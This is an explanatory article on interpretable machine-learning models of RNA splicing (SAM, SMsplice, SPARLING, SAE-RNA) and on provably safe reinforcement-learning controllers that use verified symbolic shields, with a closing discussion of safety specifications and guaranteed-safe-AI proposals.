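Biologists can use the model to explain individual predictions in terms of named proteins. For example, exon 54 of the gene *DNAH14* has two splice sites that are too weak for the identifier to predict by itself, but SAM finds both. When the researchers deleted binding sites from the motif layer one at a time, they found that the prediction depended mainly on sites inside the exon for two proteins, RBM41 and TRA2A. The fixed-motif model had no TRA2A site there and missed the exon. The researchers chose this example for clarity, but they can run the same analysis on any exon. A laboratory could test the explanation by mutating the TRA2A site.

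### How much of the model can a person read?

SAM is interpretable in a narrower sense than the mouse programs, because a person can read its middle layer but not the calculation that follows. Gupta and colleagues treat the Aggregator "mostly" as an opaque box, and accuracy fell when they tried simpler versions. People designed SAM's architecture and training fitted only its parameters, so it is best described as a neural network with a strongly constrained middle layer rather than a synthesized program.

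Two of the co-authors have since built SMsplice, a model with no opaque part, described in *An interpretable model of pre-mRNA splicing for animal and plant genes* (McCue and Burge, 2024). SMsplice starts with a score for each possible splice site and adds a learned score for every six-base sequence within about 80 bases of it. It then finds the arrangement of exons and introns with the highest total, taking into account how long each usually is. Because the parts add up, McCue and Burge could measure what each contributes. On human genes, the splice-site scores alone had an F1 score of 23 percent. Adding the nearby sequences raised it to 51 percent, and adding the rules about order and length raised it to 69 percent. In fish, insects and plants, the full model reached 83 to 86 percent.

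These figures can be roughly compared with SAM's F1 scores, because accuracy equals F1 when a model predicts exactly as many sites as there are. On human genes, SMsplice does about as well as SAM with fixed motifs and around ten points worse than SAM with adjusted motifs, yet a person can follow it from beginning to end. It is also closer than SAM to the Expedition's idea of a theory written as code, although its structure, too, came from people rather than from a search.

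In *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023) show that a model of splicing can be interpretable and still predict about as well as two black-box networks. They generated their own data by inserting more than 300,000 random exons, each 70 bases long, into the same artificial gene and measuring how often human cells included each one. Their model looks for a short list of sequence and structural features, adds up the strengths of those that favor inclusion, and subtracts those that favor skipping.

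The task was much easier to interpret than SAM's because only the 70 bases varied, whereas SAM has to find splice sites in whole genes, where everything around them varies. But Liao and colleagues went further in testing what their model had learned. It had identified two features they couldn't match to known ones. One was a short stretch where the RNA folds back and pairs with itself. When they changed one base to break the pairing, cells included the exon more often. Changing the matching base as well restored the pairing, and cells skipped the exon again. The same thing happened in four other exons. The second feature, a long stretch with few Gs, passed a similar test.

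Both models used existing biological knowledge, and SAM in particular started with laboratory motifs for named proteins. In the version of *SPARLING* accepted for a 2026 conference, Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama ask whether a network can discover such intermediate concepts by itself. In one test, the network saw noisy images of digits arranged in a circle and learned to list the digits in order. It was given no information about what a digit looks like or where the digits were, but its sparse layer learned to mark each digit's position and kind, with errors of less than 2 percent.

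They also prove that this has to happen if the motifs are not too close together, they contain everything needed to predict the output, changing one often changes the output, and the layer is exactly as sparse as the true motifs. The error in the motifs is then at most k times the error in the final output. But for the digit images, the formula in the proof makes k at least 70,000, so the bound is useful only if fewer than one answer in 70,000 is wrong. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that the method works.

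Splicing doesn't meet the conditions because binding sites can overlap. Without the laboratory motifs, the method did substantially better than chance on splicing but could not identify the motifs precisely. The protein names in SAM therefore depend on the laboratory data and would not have come from sparsity alone.

Another approach is to train a black box first and interpret it afterwards. Kim and Nam (2026), in *SAE-RNA*, did this with RiNALMo, a language model trained on RNA sequences. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder turned 1,280 values per base into 10,240 possible features, most of them inactive at any one time. A large language model then suggested a label for each feature based on the sequences that activated it. For example, one feature responds to runs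 of the letter C, mostly in the loops of hairpin-shaped folds.

This leaves the original model and its accuracy unchanged, which is an advantage over SAM, but it is hard to know whether the labels are right. SAM's motifs were named before training, so eCLIP data could have contradicted them. Researchers name an autoencoder's features after training, using the same kind of examples that a critic would use to check the names. Kim and Nam call their method exploratory and say that, without outside evidence, it is hard to tell a meaningful motif from a correlated pattern or noise. They propose several checks for future work, including masking a motif to see what changes, much as Gupta and colleagues did when they deleted binding sites from SAM.

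## Proving that a learned controller is safe

A wrong mouse label or splice site wastes some of a biologist's time, but a wrong decision by a car's controller can kill someone, so members of the Expedition team looked for proofs that controllers are safe. Short symbolic programs are useful here mainly because verification software can analyze them, whether or not people find them easy to read.

Controllers often learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards or penalties, and adjust. This trial and error can be dangerous, so a controller that trains in the real world has to be safe during training as well as afterwards.

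Testing can't prove that a controller is safe, because it leaves most situations untried. A proof has to cover all of them, which is hard for neural networks. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise output the input unchanged. Fifty such units have up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about a quadrillion, and a verifier may have to consider many of them.

A faster approach is abstract interpretation, which reasons about ranges of values and which Mell and colleagues used in their program search. The ranges always include every possible value, but they can be much too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is zero, but subtracting the range of x from itself gives a result between −1 and 1. Such errors can build up through the layers of a network until the final range is useless. A short linear formula has fewer steps in which errors can build up.

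Chaudhuri adds that verification is efficient when a program splits into parts that can be verified separately, which networks generally don't. Verifying a network is even harder during training, because every update changes the network and would require a new proof.

### A neural controller with a verified fallback

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, avoid verifying the network at all. The leading verification tools had failed to verify even one of their networks within half an hour. Their system, REVEL, combines a neural controller f with a symbolic controller g, called the shield. In any state s, the combined controller h does the following:

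```
if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ  then f(s)  else g(s)
```

P# is a worst-case model of the environment, which gives every state that could follow from an action. The set φ contains the states that the verifier has proved safe under the shield. It must include all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the shield must never lead out of it, even in the worst case. The "if" condition is the monitor, which lets the network act only when every possible next state is in φ.

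In an invented example, a car must stop before a wall. At the start of each second, the controller sets the car's speed for that second. The shield brakes, which lowers the speed by at least 2 m/s each second. From 10 m/s, the car travels at most 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 meters before it stops. The set φ contains the states in which the car is further from the wall than its worst-case braking distance.

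Suppose the car is 35 meters from the wall at 10 m/s:

| Action | New speed | Distance left | Braking distance | In φ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network speeds up | 12 m/s | 23 m | 30 m | no |
| Network holds speed | 10 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | yes |
| Shield brakes | 8 m/s | 27 m | 12 m | yes |

The monitor allows the network's action if it holds the car's speed, but if the network outputs an action that would speed the car up, the shield brakes instead. Either way, the car is still in φ one second later and the same argument applies, so it never reaches the wall. This holds for any network, even one that outputs random actions.

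Chaudhuri's later survey describes the same kind of controller but calls f the symbolic part and g the network. In the original paper, f is the network and g is the symbolic part. This argument needs the original labels because g is the fallback, and the network can't serve as the fallback when nobody has verified it.

### Improving the fallback during training

A fixed shield can limit the network's performance. Suppose the shield in the example slowed the car by only 1 m/s each second. Stopping from 10 m/s would then take 45 meters, and the monitor would keep the car at least 35 meters from the wall at that speed. Earlier methods fixed the safe behavior before training began. REVEL updates it by repeating three steps, starting from a shield that a person wrote and the verifier proved safe.

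The first step, "lift", trains a network to imitate the current shield and joins the two in the combined form. The second, "update", uses gradient descent to lower the network's cost, for example the time the car takes to arrive. Neither step changes g or φ, so the proof still holds.

The third step, "project", turns what the network has learned into a new shield. REVEL's shields are piecewise linear, which means they divide the possible states into regions and use one linear formula in each. The algorithm splits a region in two, fits a formula to the network's behavior in each half, and keeps the split if the new shield imitates the combined controller better. While fitting, it uses abstract interpretation to prove that a small range of values around the current parameters is safe, and it keeps the parameters within that range. It then computes a new range around the new values. This way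 it has to verify only a small part of the possible controllers.

In the car example, suppose the network now tends to brake later and harder. If the projection finds a shield that brakes by 2 m/s and proves it safe, the required distance falls from 45 meters to 20. The network then has more room to explore in the next round.

Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the shields are from the best possible one. Averaged over T rounds, the expected extra cost is at most of the order of

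σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in the projection, β the bias from sampling, and L how sharply the gradient can change. The last factor, ζ, limits how often the shield intervenes, which matters because the network learns nothing useful from decisions the shield makes for it. More rounds reduce only the 1/T term, so the other errors can remain however long training lasts. The proof also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the controller, which rules out poor local optima but is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

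### Results on ten control problems

The researchers tested REVEL on ten simulated problems, including adaptive cruise control, a pendulum and robots that had to avoid obstacles. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning method to which they added a penalty for safety violations, and with CPO, which is designed for safe exploration. They also tested a version of REVEL with a fixed shield. The table gives the average number of safety violations per training run for six of the problems, and the share of REVEL's training time that went into building shields:

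| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition on eight of the ten problems. Anderson and colleagues give no measured count for REVEL because the proof excludes violations. A count would have been a useful check on the software, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't guarantee that its implementation has no bugs.

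REVEL gave up little performance for safety. It matched or beat DDPG on seven problems and was slightly worse on two. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It also beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin, which is the best evidence that updating the shield is worthwhile. In cruise control, the DDPG and CPO cars hit the car in front. REVEL's car closed the gap faster than the fixed-shield car, which slowed down first, and still avoided a crash.

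The main drawback was computing time. On the two-dimensional noisy road, REVEL took 16 minutes to update the network and about seven hours to build shields. Cruise control and the pendulum took much less time because their safety conditions are simpler.

### What the proof assumes

REVEL's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment. If the road in the car example is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 1 m/s each second, the car needs 45 meters to stop and hits the wall, even though the proof contains no error. Anderson and colleagues built the worst-case models by hand from the physics of each problem, and replaced curves such as sines with straight lines above and below them. This is feasible for a pendulum but much harder for a city street. The safety conditions in the experiments also covered only a limited time.

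Three of the same researchers later removed the need for a handwritten model. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, describe SPICE, which learns a model of a single time step from data. It then works backwards from the safety condition to find which actions are allowed now. In one of their examples, a car has a speed of 0.9 and a limit of 1. An acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, give or take 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps, whatever the error, the car must satisfy

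0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1  and  0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

So a₀ can be at most 0.9, and a₀ + a₁ at most 0.8. If the network proposes a₀ = 1 and the car can't brake in the second step, SPICE reduces a₀ to 0.8, the closest safe value.

Because the model comes from data, the guarantee is only statistical. If the chance of a serious model error is 1 percent per step, the probability that the car is still safe after five steps is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. SPICE has no guarantee for the first round of training, when it has no model yet.

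The researchers report that SPICE had 89 percent fewer violations than CPO on REVEL's ten problems, based on the geometric mean of the ratios for each problem. Two problems on which SPICE did extremely well strongly affect that figure. In total, CPO had 13,727 violations and SPICE had 4,607, a reduction of 66 percent. SPICE still had 1,861 violations on one of the obstacle problems, where REVEL's proof rules out any. That is a serious drawback, but SPICE does not require anyone to write the model, which often nobody can do.

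The program also has to be small enough to verify. REVEL meets this requirement by keeping the network out of the proof, but that works only if a simple fallback exists. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, instead train the network so that the program around it becomes easier to prove safe. One of their examples is this program, where x is between −5 and 5 and the result z must not exceed 1:

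```
y = network(x)
if y ≤ 1  then z = x + 10
          else z = x − 5
```

The "then" branch always gives a z of at least 5, which is unsafe, and the "else" branch never gives more than 0. The program is safe only if the network keeps y above 1. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the network to do this, because a small change in y usually has no effect on z.

The method, called DSE, treats the choice of branch as a matter of probability. If the network's output ranges from −2 to 2, three quarters of that range leads to the unsafe branch, so DSE gives that path a probability of 0.75. It samples paths, calculates how unsafe each could be in the worst case, and follows the gradient of the average:

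E[∇ unsafety] + E[unsafety × ∇ log p]

The first term makes each path safer. The second makes unsafe paths less probable, and in this example it pushes y above 1.

Yang and Chaudhuri tested DSE on a thermostat, two vehicles on a racetrack, an aircraft avoiding a collision, and a cart balancing a pole. A separate verifier then divided the starting conditions into at least 10,000 small regions and checked the paths from each. With only 200 training examples, DSE produced programs in which about 80 percent of these paths were provably safe. Training on data alone, or with an extended version of an earlier method called DiffAI, failed to produce safe programs on three of the four tasks. More data could not have helped on the racetrack, because the examples came from a planner that ignored the other vehicle.

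A figure of 80 percent is well short of proving the whole program safe. The remaining paths may be safe but unproven because the verifier's ranges are too wide, or they may contain a real crash. A low unsafety score during training doesn't prove safety either, because sampling can miss a rare path.

The Expedition was not the only source of money for this research. NSF's repository lists *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* under award 1918839, MIT's part of the Expedition, although the number printed in the paper is 1918889. It lists *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* under award 2033851, which appears to be another part of the Expedition. Yang and Chaudhuri credit a different NSF award, and Chaudhuri's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) includes a separate NSF grant with Dillig for work on provably safe deep learning.

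### Tasks without a written safety condition

All of these methods need a safety condition that a computer can check, such as "the distance to the wall is greater than zero". Many tasks have no such condition. Nobody knows how to write "give good medical advice" or "don't mislead the user" as a set of inequalities, so a verifier has nothing to prove. Even a simple condition can fail to guarantee safety. If a car's sensor measures the distance from the front axle, the bumper can hit the wall while the condition still holds. Anderson and colleagues warn in the REVEL paper that correct specifications are hard to write, and that inexpert users may feel "an unwarranted sense of security."

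One reply is that language models could do much of this work. They can now write difficult proofs that a computer can check. Chaudhuri's survey describes language-model agents that run and analyze the code they write, then use the results to guide the next attempt. On his UT Austin page, he presents teaching computers to write code and solve mathematical problems as a route to trustworthy AI.

This reply is stronger for proofs than for specifications. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so the language model doesn't have to be reliable. No similar checker can tell whether a specification captures what people want. A language model can suggest conditions an engineer forgot, or find cases where a draft gives the wrong answer, but somebody still has to judge the result.

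Some AI safety researchers want similar guarantees for far more general systems. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should come with proofs that it meets safety requirements set by people. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which consists of a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. REVEL has a small version of each part. Its experiments show that the combination can work, but people wrote every model and safety condition by hand, and verification still took hours for some of the simulated problems.

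Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama wrote an article for Politico about the October 2023 US executive order on AI (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). In a passage quoted by MIT News, they warn that as training becomes cheaper, such rules could start to hurt independent researchers and small companies, "whose work will be necessary to keep a fast-moving technology in check."
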